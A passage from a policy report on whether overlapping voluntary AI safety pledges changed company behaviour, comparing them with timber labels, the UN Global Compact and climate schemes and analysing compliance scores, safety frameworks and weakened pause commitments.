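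Neither law required companies to join the FSC or the PEFC, but both laws made certification more useful. Demand for certification and legality checks rose significantly among American firms after 2008, and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative rewrote its rules to include the Lacey Act's requirements. Some scholars feared that companies would instead settle for proving their wood was legal and lose interest in sustainability. Overdevest and Zeitlin thought this less likely, though they were writing before the European rules had taken full effect. In *Experimentalist Interactions*, Zeitlin and Overdevest (2019) saw "something approaching a joined-up transnational timber legality regime". They were assessing their own earlier thesis, and their conclusion was about legality, which is a lower bar than sustainability.

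Like these schemes, the AI pledges had several sponsors and contained promises similar to one another. But a forest owner who joined the PEFC had submitted to some kind of certification, and a buyer could refuse wood without the right label. An AI company that signed the Seoul commitments received no certificate to show customers. The comparisons between timber schemes worked because they reached people who were deciding what to buy.

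### When does a weaker label do harm?

Forests may not have been better off for having the weaker scheme, even after it raised its standards. Without the PEFC, some of its members might have joined the FSC, while others would have joined no scheme. Fischer and Lyon built a formal model of this trade-off.

The model has many firms, each of which can improve its environmental performance by some amount *s*. The cost per unit of improvement, θ, varies between firms. Consumers will pay more for a greener product, with each further improvement adding less to the price, but they can't tell how green a product is unless it has a label. An NGO sets the standard for one label to maximise total environmental improvement, and an industry association sets the standard for another to maximise the industry's profits. Both labels are always accurate, and consumers know exactly what each one means. Each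 firm then chooses the NGO's strict label, the industry's weak label or no label, depending on which earns it the most.

If only one label exists, the NGO's is stricter than the industry association's would be, under fairly general assumptions about how costs vary. If both exist and the industry's is the weaker, the association sets its standard lower than it would have alone, because the firms with the lowest costs have gone to the NGO's label and those left find improvement expensive. The NGO may respond by tightening or loosening its own standard. Industry profits are always higher with both labels than with the industry's alone. The total environmental benefit can be higher or lower than with the NGO's label alone.

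One of their numerical cases shows why. Firms' unit costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, and a standard of *s* adds ln(1 + *s*) to the price. The NGO sets a strict standard of 9, which adds 2.30, and the association sets a weak one of 1.53, which adds 0.93. A firm with a unit cost of 0.2 would gain 2.30 − 1.80 = 0.50 from the strict label but 0.93 − 0.31 = 0.62 from the weak one, so it switches to the weak one. A firm with a unit cost of 0.5 would lose money on the strict label but gains 0.93 − 0.77 = 0.16 from the weak one, so it improves a little instead of doing nothing. The strict label's share of firms falls from 15.6% to 8.4%, and the weak label attracts 42.3%. The harm from firms that switch to the weak label exactly cancels the benefit from firms that would otherwise have done nothing, as it always does in this model when costs are evenly spread.

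With other cost patterns, they don't cancel. Suppose 20 firms have a strict label that requires 10 units of improvement. A weak label requiring 4 units then appears, and half of those firms switch to it, while the strict standard stays the same.

| | Strict label alone | Weak label attracts 10 new firms | Weak label attracts 30 new firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the strict label (10 units each) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
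| Firms that switched to the weak label (4 units each) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Firms new to labelling (4 units each) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Total improvement | 200 | 180 | 260 |

Each firm that switches to the weak label reduces the total by 6 units, so ten switches reduce it by 60. Each newcomer adds 4, so the weak label does harm if it brings in fewer than 15 newcomers and good if more.

Fischer and Lyon ran simulations to see which result is more likely. When most firms can improve cheaply, most would have adopted a strict label anyway, and a weaker rival mainly lets them do less. When only a few can, the rest would not have adopted the strict label, so a second label adds some environmental benefit. Whenever the NGO loosened its standard to compete, the environment was worse off. They suggest that several labels may be useful while an industry is new to labelling, and that merging them may work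 better later. In their model, adding a weak label to a strict one may do harm, but adding a strict label to a weak one always helps, because the NGO enters only if it can increase the total environmental benefit.

Companies can sign every AI pledge, so joining a looser one doesn't cause the loss that comes from switching. A looser pledge that attracts new organisations could then be pure gain. Canada's code attracted many organisations that had made no commitments in Washington, but that helps only if they went on to do something new. For example, it is not obvious what Quebec's regulator of real-estate brokers would have done differently because of the code. The loss could still arise later if a company that had signed both a strict pledge and a loose one followed only the loose one.

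Fischer and Lyon's model seems to conflict with the history of timber labels. It predicts that competition will lower the industry's standard, but that standard rose. The mismatch probably arises because the model leaves out campaigning. Fischer and Lyon mention this omission and suggest that future work let the NGO attack the industry's label and reduce demand for it, as the forest NGOs did.

The assumption that consumers understand every label is also optimistic. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010) modelled consumers who are unsure what standard a label represents, and found that even slight uncertainty can make labels less informative as their number grows. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* presents another model, in which competition among a fixed set of NGOs raises standards but the arrival of NGOs with new labels lowers them. Both findings are relevant to the AI pledges, which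 multiplied within two years and have been hard even for specialists to interpret. But the pledges' sponsors were governments, which had many other interests and less need than a labelling body to attract members.

### Joining a code that nobody enforces

A firm must meet a standard before it can use a label. Joining the United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, requires much less. A company sends a letter in which its chief executive supports the Compact's ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It then has to report on its progress every year, but the Compact doesn't check the reports. Until 2009, the Compact removed a company from its list after four years without a report. Since then, it has done so after two.

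The founders chose this design on purpose. John Ruggie, who did much of the thinking behind the Compact, described it as a forum in which companies would learn from one another and good practice would drive out bad. Georg Kell, its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments", and that it was easy to join so that companies with serious problems could take part and improve. Critics called the result "bluewashing", meaning that companies were using their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve their image.

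Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested the two views on 2,950 American companies, only 42 of them members, between 2000 and 2010. They used ratings by KLD, a firm that scored companies on social and environmental conduct. KLD recorded "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human-rights policy, separately from "concerns", such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions or labour controversies in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as mostly cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. Earlier research supports this distinction for the environment, where KLD's concerns tracked pollution and breaches of regulations but its strengths did not.

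Companies that went on to join already had more strengths and more concerns than others, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would mislead. The main analysis therefore compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years.

Strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations more among members than among non-members (standard error 0.27). Concerns also rose, by 0.71 standard deviations (standard error 0.17), so members got worse on that measure. These figures are large because most companies scored zero on everything, so one extra mark puts a company far from the average. In raw terms, joining was associated with about one additional strength and half an additional concern.

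The pattern held under most of the other methods the researchers tried, though its size varied a lot. When they compared members only with companies of similar size, profits and industry, the rise in strengths fell to 0.89 standard deviations and the rise in concerns to 0.36. In one model that counted marks, the change in strengths was no longer statistically significant and the change in concerns was only marginally significant. The effects were several times larger when the researchers predicted whether a company would join from the number of other companies in its industry that had joined. That method is valid only if other companies' membership affects a company's ratings solely by encouraging it to join, which is doubtful if a scandal can hit a whole industry, lower every company's ratings and prompt several to join at once.

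The safest conclusion is that membership did not improve the conduct that was expensive to change. It is much less certain that membership made that conduct worse, because companies may have joined when they saw trouble coming, and with only 42 members, a few unlucky ones could have affected the result. The study also covers only large, publicly traded American companies. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a prestigious sponsor, a set of principles and regular contact with other members are enough to improve conduct.

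The Compact is a single code, so it can't show the effects of overlap, but its design closely resembles that of the AI pledges. Both offered companies an association with a respected public body in exchange for a statement of intent, and both relied on companies to describe their own progress. If one such code leads mainly to cheap changes, more codes like it would strengthen accountability only if they added something the first lacked.

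The chemical industry's experience suggests that outside checks can make a voluntary code more effective. Berliner and Prakash recount that early studies of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety and environment programme, found little benefit from membership. In 2005 the programme introduced third-party checks, and later research found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. Because many of the same companies had made much the same promises before and after the change, this is better evidence for verification than a comparison between two unrelated programmes. But verification doesn't always work. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, have found improvements in some places and none in others.

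### Many climate schemes, plenty of data

Climate policy has far more voluntary schemes than forestry, and many ask their members to report information. *Hybrid accountability in cooperative initiatives for global climate governance* (Widerberg, Pattberg and Brouwer, 2019) draws on a database of 89 initiatives involving various combinations of governments, companies, cities and campaign groups. More than 40% set standards for their members or have them commit to climate action, for instance by publicly stating a target for cutting emissions. One scheme, CDP, holds environmental data from over 5,000 companies, and another gathers reports from more than 600 cities and local governments.

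All this should make it easier to hold members to their promises, yet global emissions kept rising. Widerberg and colleagues call this an "accountability trap," a term they borrow from the political scientists Teresa Kramarz and Susan Park for when accountability procedures multiply while the environment continues to deteriorate. Rising emissions are a crude test of the schemes, because emissions might have risen faster without them, and many large emitters never joined one. The 40% figure is also limited, because it counts schemes that ask something of their members but doesn't measure whether the members did it.

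*Accountability Challenges in the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Widerberg and Pattberg, 2017), an earlier article using the same database, identified more specific problems. Responsibility was shifting from the UN climate convention to a looser network, where it was harder to follow. Despite abundant data, monitoring and reporting remained an urgent problem, especially when it came to what the schemes had achieved. Nobody understood well what sanctions were available or whether they worked.

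The Portfolio Decarbonization Coalition, which encourages investors to move money away from high-carbon assets, shows how the first problem arises. The UN's environment agency runs it with a Swedish pension fund, a European asset manager and CDP. Widerberg and colleagues ask who in such an arrangement is ultimately responsible for ensuring that the organisations involved keep their commitments. A government answers to voters, a fund manager to clients and a campaign group to its supporters, and none of these audiences is watching the coalition as a whole. That leaves pressure from reputation, markets and peers, as under the AI pledges.

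Five AI pledges are much easier to keep track of than 89 climate initiatives, so confusion is a smaller problem for AI, but its results are harder to measure. Climate schemes can ask companies to report their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and several follow common accounting standards. AI companies have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is or how much a safety measure reduced the danger, so their reports tend to describe what they did. The climate record suggests that more such reports will not add much accountability unless someone can compare them with results.

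### The conditions that recur

Independent verification made the clearest difference. The FSC had outside auditors from the beginning, its rivals added them under pressure, and Responsible Care improved once it had them. The Global Compact had no outside auditors and produced mostly cosmetic changes.

Verification also needs an audience that can tell strong schemes from weak ones and has a reason to care. Retailers and public purchasers were that audience for timber. Denmark, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK, Japan and New Zealand all accept private certificates as evidence that the wood they buy is legal or sustainable, so a scheme stands to lose if they stop accepting its certificates. The Global Compact, by contrast, offered diligent and negligent members the same association with the UN.

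Laws backing up voluntary codes seem to have done less to raise written standards than to reach companies that no campaign had touched. Timber schemes were already converging before the American and European laws passed, but under those laws even a trader who ignores labels has to show that the wood is legal. The laws also gave public authorities a reason to examine the private schemes.

The first four AI pledges had very little independent verification, commercial reward or pressure from buyers when governments announced them. Canada's code came nearest to independent verification by asking for outside audits of systems open to the public, but the developer commissions the audit. The White House, G7 and Seoul texts included no arrangement for anyone to check whether companies had kept their word. Testing by outside experts is useful, but it checks the model rather than whether the company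 kept its promises. None of the four came with a label or a preference in government purchasing, so a company that took its promises seriously gained no commercial advantage over one that didn't. Researchers and journalists could still publish comparisons, as the forest NGOs did, but they had no equivalent of the retailer who might stop buying.

The EU code is the exception because the AI Act backs it. Its legal position is similar to that of a recognised timber scheme, and the regulator has reason to distinguish companies that follow it from companies that only sign it. But the timber rules allowed several competing schemes and made the Commission responsible for checking that they worked. For AI, the Commission endorsed a single code that it had sponsored itself, and the earlier pledges have no standing under the Act.

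## Did repeating the promises lead companies to keep them?

The AI pledges had no equivalent of the auditors who inspect certified forests, so most of the evidence on whether companies kept them comes from outsiders reading what the companies chose to publish. The most thorough review, by Wang and colleagues, scored all sixteen White House signatories on all eight commitments. The average company had published proof of keeping a little over half of what it promised.

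That average combines the nine of the sixteen companies that made the same promises again in Seoul in May 2024 with the seven that didn't, so it can't show whether repetition helped. Comparing the two groups gives a weak first answer. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to track because it had a deadline and anyone could see who met it.

### Turning promises into scores

The researchers took the wording of their thirty yes-or-no questions from the White House text. The seventh commitment, for example, produced four questions, because in it companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. "Empowering" has no fixed meaning, so the researchers had to define it. A company passed that question if it named a trust and safety team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources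 or the authority to deal with risks.

They then looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. If a question concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship. A company got a point if its documents showed it had kept the promise, and no point if the documents fell short or didn't exist.

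Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call that rate substantial agreement, which seems a little generous, because two people who answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the combinations. They attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. If two specialists on the same project disagreed about a quarter of the time, a company and its critics will probably disagree at least as often.

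The scores can be too low or too high. A company scores too low if it kept a promise but published nothing about it, which is quite likely for security. Some scores are too high because the researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

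### Which promises did companies keep?

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM scored 53.3%, the average. Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe scored 50.0%, Cohere 43.3%, and Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 36.7%. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

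The paper's figures are inconsistent in places. It lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its average for the eight companies that joined in September 2023 is correct only if Adobe scored 50.0%. The results section gives an overall average of 53.3%, which matches the company scores, but the abstract gives 52% on the journal's website and 54% in the published proceedings.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The abstracts give the average score as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% is possible. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five could have earned at most two of the three points each, for an average of at most 20.8%.

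The commitment on labelling AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92.2%, but half the companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models. Each of them received four points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9%, still higher than for any other commitment.

The individual questions show more clearly what companies had and hadn't done.

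| Part of a promise | Companies with published proof (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of the model | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Test for every type of risk that the White House listed | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
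| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, and the researchers attributed the perfect score for such reporting to market forces. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed agreements giving the Institute direct access to their models.

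Companies appear to have complied selectively, but they neglected cheap commitments as well as expensive ones. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which costs little compared with protecting a model from spies. Eight companies scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws, which is also fairly cheap and works better if people know about it. Cost therefore explains compliance less well than whether a company already had its own reasons to act.

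An earlier, less formal check had similar results. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. The journalist found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

By the time the scoring ended, companies had promised in Washington and again in Seoul to protect model weights, and the G7 code contained a similar promise. Yet this promise had the lowest score. That counts against the idea that repetition makes companies keep costly promises, or at least show that they have. The evidence isn't decisive, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep security measures secret. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three security indicators with public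 evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

The Seoul commitments repeated all eight White House commitments, so the scores can't show whether companies keep repeated promises better than promises they made once. The scores do allow a comparison between companies that signed twice and companies that signed once.

### Did companies that signed twice do better?

They appear to have done much better. The table groups the company scores by whether each company was on the original Seoul list of May 2024. The averages are this report's calculations and don't appear in the paper.

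| Companies included | Signed at Seoul | Did not sign at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 64.4% (9 companies) | 39.0% (7 companies) |
| Without members of the Frontier Model Forum | 44.4% (3 companies) | 39.0% (7 companies) |
| Without those members or Apple | 44.4% (3 companies) | 43.3% (6 companies) |

The gap of 25 percentage points between the companies that signed at Seoul and those that did not shrinks to 1.1 points when Apple and the members of the Frontier Model Forum are excluded. The Forum is an industry association for safety work at the leading AI developers. Its six members at the time, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all signed at Seoul and had the six highest scores. Without them, the Seoul group consists of IBM (53.3%), Cohere (43.3%) and Inflection (36.7%), which average 44.4%. Apple's very low score accounts for most of the remaining gap. The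 final 1.1 points are equivalent to one of those three companies meeting one more indicator.

The result depends slightly on whether Nvidia counts as a Seoul signatory. It joined after the original sixteen, and the UK government added the later names to its list on 7 February 2025, after the scoring period had ended. If Nvidia is counted anyway, the three comparisons become 63% against 37%, 46% against 37%, and 46% against 42%, so the gap still mostly disappears.

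Selection is the most likely explanation. Large developers with safety staff, research budgets and a public reputation to protect were more likely to attend a summit and sign, and more likely to publish the documents that earn points. They would probably have scored well without the Seoul commitments. Among the companies that signed the White House commitments, those that joined in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the early group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

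The early signatories were the six later members of the Forum plus Inflection. Joining early, belonging to the Forum and signing at Seoul therefore describe almost the same companies, and sixteen scores are too few to separate the three. Inflection is the exception, because it was among the first to sign in Washington, endorsed the G7 code and signed again in Seoul without belonging to the Forum. It scored the same as Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, none of which was on the original Seoul list. Cohere and IBM, which also signed Canada's code, scored below average and exactly average respectively. Three companies prove little, but if repeated signing had a large effect, it should show in their scores.

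One reason to keep the Forum's members in is that the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help them comply with voluntary commitments. If the Seoul summit changed companies' behaviour through the Forum, leaving its members out would hide that effect. But four of the six had founded the Forum ten months before Seoul, and nobody scored them before and after the summit. A before-and-after comparison would be much better evidence. In the study of the UN Global Compact, such a comparison showed that members had differed from other companies before they joined.

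Timing also limits the comparison. Companies had only about seven months between the Seoul summit and the end of the scoring period to change anything and publish proof of it. The scores also don't measure whether companies kept the main new promise made in Seoul, which concerned safety frameworks. They are based on the White House text, which didn't include such frameworks, and the evidence stops six weeks before the frameworks were due. The scores also don't cover the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which arose in 2025, a few months after Google had earned one of the highest scores.

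### The promise to publish a safety framework

In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three of the original sixteen signatories had published one before making the promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

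The other thirteen companies still had to produce a framework, and seven did so in time. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework in August 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, the Emirati firm G42 and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Six companies in three countries probably did not publish within days of each other by coincidence. The timing is the clearest sign in the record that a voluntary AI promise changed what companies did.

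Progress then nearly stopped. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers all twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by late 2025. It shows the following:

| Status in late 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
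| Published something narrower (2) | IBM summarised its existing governance practices; Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework, the same number as when the Paris summit opened. So companies that missed the deadline generally still had no framework. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still hadn't published one by June 2026, more than a year late.

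The deadline seems to have given companies that were willing to comply a common date to work toward, but it did not influence the rest. One would expect this from a precise promise without penalties. The promise set a clear standard, which the White House commitments did not, so outsiders could tell which companies had broken it, but those companies had little to lose.

The count also doesn't measure how much the companies promised, and a company could publish a framework on time while promising rather little. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised some of its security protections only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially practicable. Google DeepMind said in its framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Neither qualification came from the Seoul text.

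### What happened to the promise to pause?

A safety framework matters mainly for what a company does when its tests go badly. In the Seoul text, companies agreed to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This is the most expensive promise in any of the pledges, since keeping it could mean giving up a finished product while a competitor sells one.

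An earlier version of Anthropic's policy promised that the company would pause unilaterally once a model crossed certain thresholds, the researcher Sabina Nong said in an interview reported by Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, commits the company only to consider pausing, and only if its competitors do the same.

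Anthropic justified the change by arguing that pausing while less careful developers "plowed ahead could result in a world that is less safe", according to Foxxelabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. This is a serious argument, because if the most cautious developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, the careless developer will have the most advanced models and the cautious one will lose its influence over customers, researchers and governments.

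But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. In theory, a joint promise should solve this. Sixteen companies accepted the same limit on the same day in Seoul, partly so that each would know the others had too. Judging by its reasoning, Anthropic took little assurance from this. It may have doubted that other signatories would keep their word, or worried about developers that had never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. More signatures would help with the second worry but not the first, which requires some way to check what competitors are doing.

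The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The index describes Meta as having backslid, but Nong, who led the evidence gathering for it, told Krishan that Meta had dropped its commitment entirely.

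One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". That may exaggerate one company's influence, because Google's framework already had its condition about competitors a year earlier. But the reviewer is right that the retreat did some harm, since Anthropic had the firmest pledge of the four and other companies now have less reason to fear comparison with it.

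Several news stories reported these findings without independently confirming them. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR stations carried, refers to "a new third-party review", which is the Index itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the same report and cautions that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

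The frameworks have improved in other ways. The Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding sections on manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta's new version describes its threat modelling in more detail, and Anthropic's now provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. These changes add to what a company studies or discloses, but none requires it to withhold a product. The promise that could have required that became weaker over the same period.

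Some companies that had weakened their own promises to pause later backed the idea of a joint pause. According to the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. None of the companies promised to pause first, and none of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause.

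### How do the newer grades compare?

The Index and the White House scores measure different things. For the White House scores, Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had published evidence of keeping particular promises. For the Index, seven experts graded nine companies' safety practices against an absolute standard, using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades. Their evidence included public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered.

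Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The four companies that appear in both studies rank in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. This is further reason to think that both studies mostly reflect lasting differences between companies, such as their resources and how much they publish, rather than the effect of any particular pledge.

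The two assessments differ far more in the scores they give than in how they rank the companies. OpenAI had published evidence for 83% of the White House indicators at the end of 2024 and got a C from the Index eighteen months later. Its conduct may have worsened, but much of the difference comes from what each assessment measures. A company earns a point on the White House indicators for reporting a safety evaluation, whereas the Index's reviewers can mark it down because nobody independent checked the result. A company can therefore score well on keeping a vague promise and still have mediocre safety practices.

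The Index also includes two companies that signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | C | 2.01 |
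| Meta | Signed | Declined | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | No public position | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public position | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | Signed one chapter | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | F | 0.33 |

Nationality explains which of these nine companies have a framework even better than signing the Seoul pledge does. Five of the seven signatories have one and neither non-signatory does, which seems to favour the pledge, but every American company has one and no other company does. Both non-signatories are Chinese, as is Z.ai, which signed but has no framework. METR's longer list weakens the nationality explanation, since Naver, G42 and Cohere aren't American and have published frameworks.

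Mistral's record is the hardest to reconcile with the view that repeating promises helps. It signed in Seoul and again in Brussels, but came last in the Index, behind two companies that had signed neither text. Mistral told Axios that the Index's approach penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That could explain some of its low grades, but not its failure to publish a framework, since Meta had also released open models when it published one in time for the Paris summit.

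Eight of the nine companies were also graded in the previous edition, in December 2025. By July 2026, four of them had lower grades (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), three were unchanged, and only Meta had improved. This comparison should be read cautiously, because the Institute had added two indicators and small changes can move a company across a grade boundary. But Meta improved after refusing to sign the EU code, while OpenAI signed it and its grade fell. If another signature made companies more careful, one would expect the opposite.

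Companies must also put a framework into practice after publishing it. According to the Index, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their published policies into practice by mid-2026, two years after Seoul, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. The reviewers found that few thresholds were numerical, that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers, and that xAI had not named anyone to decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Those gaps make it hard to tell whether a company has broken its own policy.

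### Would frameworks have spread anyway?

Safety frameworks were spreading before governments asked for them in Seoul. Anthropic published the first, OpenAI followed within three months, and by May 2024 three leading developers had one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon might well have published something similar by 2025 without any promise to a government. They compete with the first three for staff and customers, and all six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which was writing guidance on putting such frameworks into practice.

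Regulation also pushed companies to publish frameworks. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and later laws in California and New York require large developers to publish them. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller versions that companies released in 2026 to approaching American and European deadlines. Those versions are therefore poor evidence that the Seoul promise still influences companies, because a promise to write a framework explains little once the law requires one.

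These arguments are weaker for the first round of publications. The American state laws didn't exist in February 2025, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were six months away. Competition among the leading developers also can't easily explain why Naver or G42 published a framework, or why so many companies finished theirs in the same few days. The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish frameworks months earlier and a few to publish ones they otherwise wouldn't have, but they made no difference to whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one.

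Even this modest success came mostly from a new promise with a deadline. The same document repeated the eight older commitments without deadlines, and they produced no comparable surge in activity.

A fairer test of repeating a promise came in 2025, when the EU code also asked providers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework. Two companies that had missed the Seoul deadline, IBM and Mistral, signed the code. IBM had published only a summary of its practices, and Mistral had published nothing. IBM's entry on METR's list had not changed by late 2025, and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026. Either company may have thought its models weren't advanced enough for the requirement to apply, or may have prepared a framework for the European Commission without publishing it. On the public evidence, though, signing the code did not lead either company to keep its Seoul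 promise.

The White House has since returned to dated promises. In September 2026 it announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that contained four commitments and no deadlines. Deadlines followed in December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

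Some of these promises repeat earlier ones. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in July 2023 to empower trust and safety teams, and Nvidia made the same promise that September, but by the end of 2024 only Google had shown that it had kept it. The external auditor is a more substantial addition, since none of the earlier White House promises provided for anyone to check whether companies kept them. If Seoul is a guide, most of the six will hire one on time. But the accord is still voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

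## Did overlapping pledges give critics more to work with?

Until auditors check the pledges, an outsider who thinks a company has broken a promise can do little except say so in public. In March 2025, Google released its most capable model without a safety report, which gave critics a chance to find out whether several pledges make such complaints more effective.

### Holding the powerful to their own words

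In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called the critics' basic tactic accountability politics. Campaigners draw attention to the gap between a powerful actor's conduct and a principle it has publicly endorsed. One of the book's examples is the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which the Soviet Union and its allies accepted human rights provisions. Dissidents in Moscow and elsewhere then set up groups to monitor whether their governments honoured them.

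In *The Community Trap* (2001), Frank Schimmelfennig described a stronger version, usually called rhetorical entrapment. Several EU members had material reasons to resist admitting the poorer countries of Central and Eastern Europe, which would compete with them for farm and regional subsidies. But they had spent decades saying that European integration was for all of Europe's democracies. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this, and the opponents eventually gave in because refusing would have lost them credibility with the other members.

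The tactic needs a promise clear enough to show when the target has broken it, and a target that cares what the audience thinks. Several overlapping texts might help with both. If one doesn't cover a subject, another may have a usable clause, and each sponsor brings its own politicians and journalists, who can claim a stake in any breach. But more texts also give critics more chances to cite the wrong one.

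### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card. It labelled the model "experimental" and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days, *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quoted the reporting clauses of the White House and Seoul commitments together and argued that Google had broken its word.

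According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no model card because the model was an experimental release. She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

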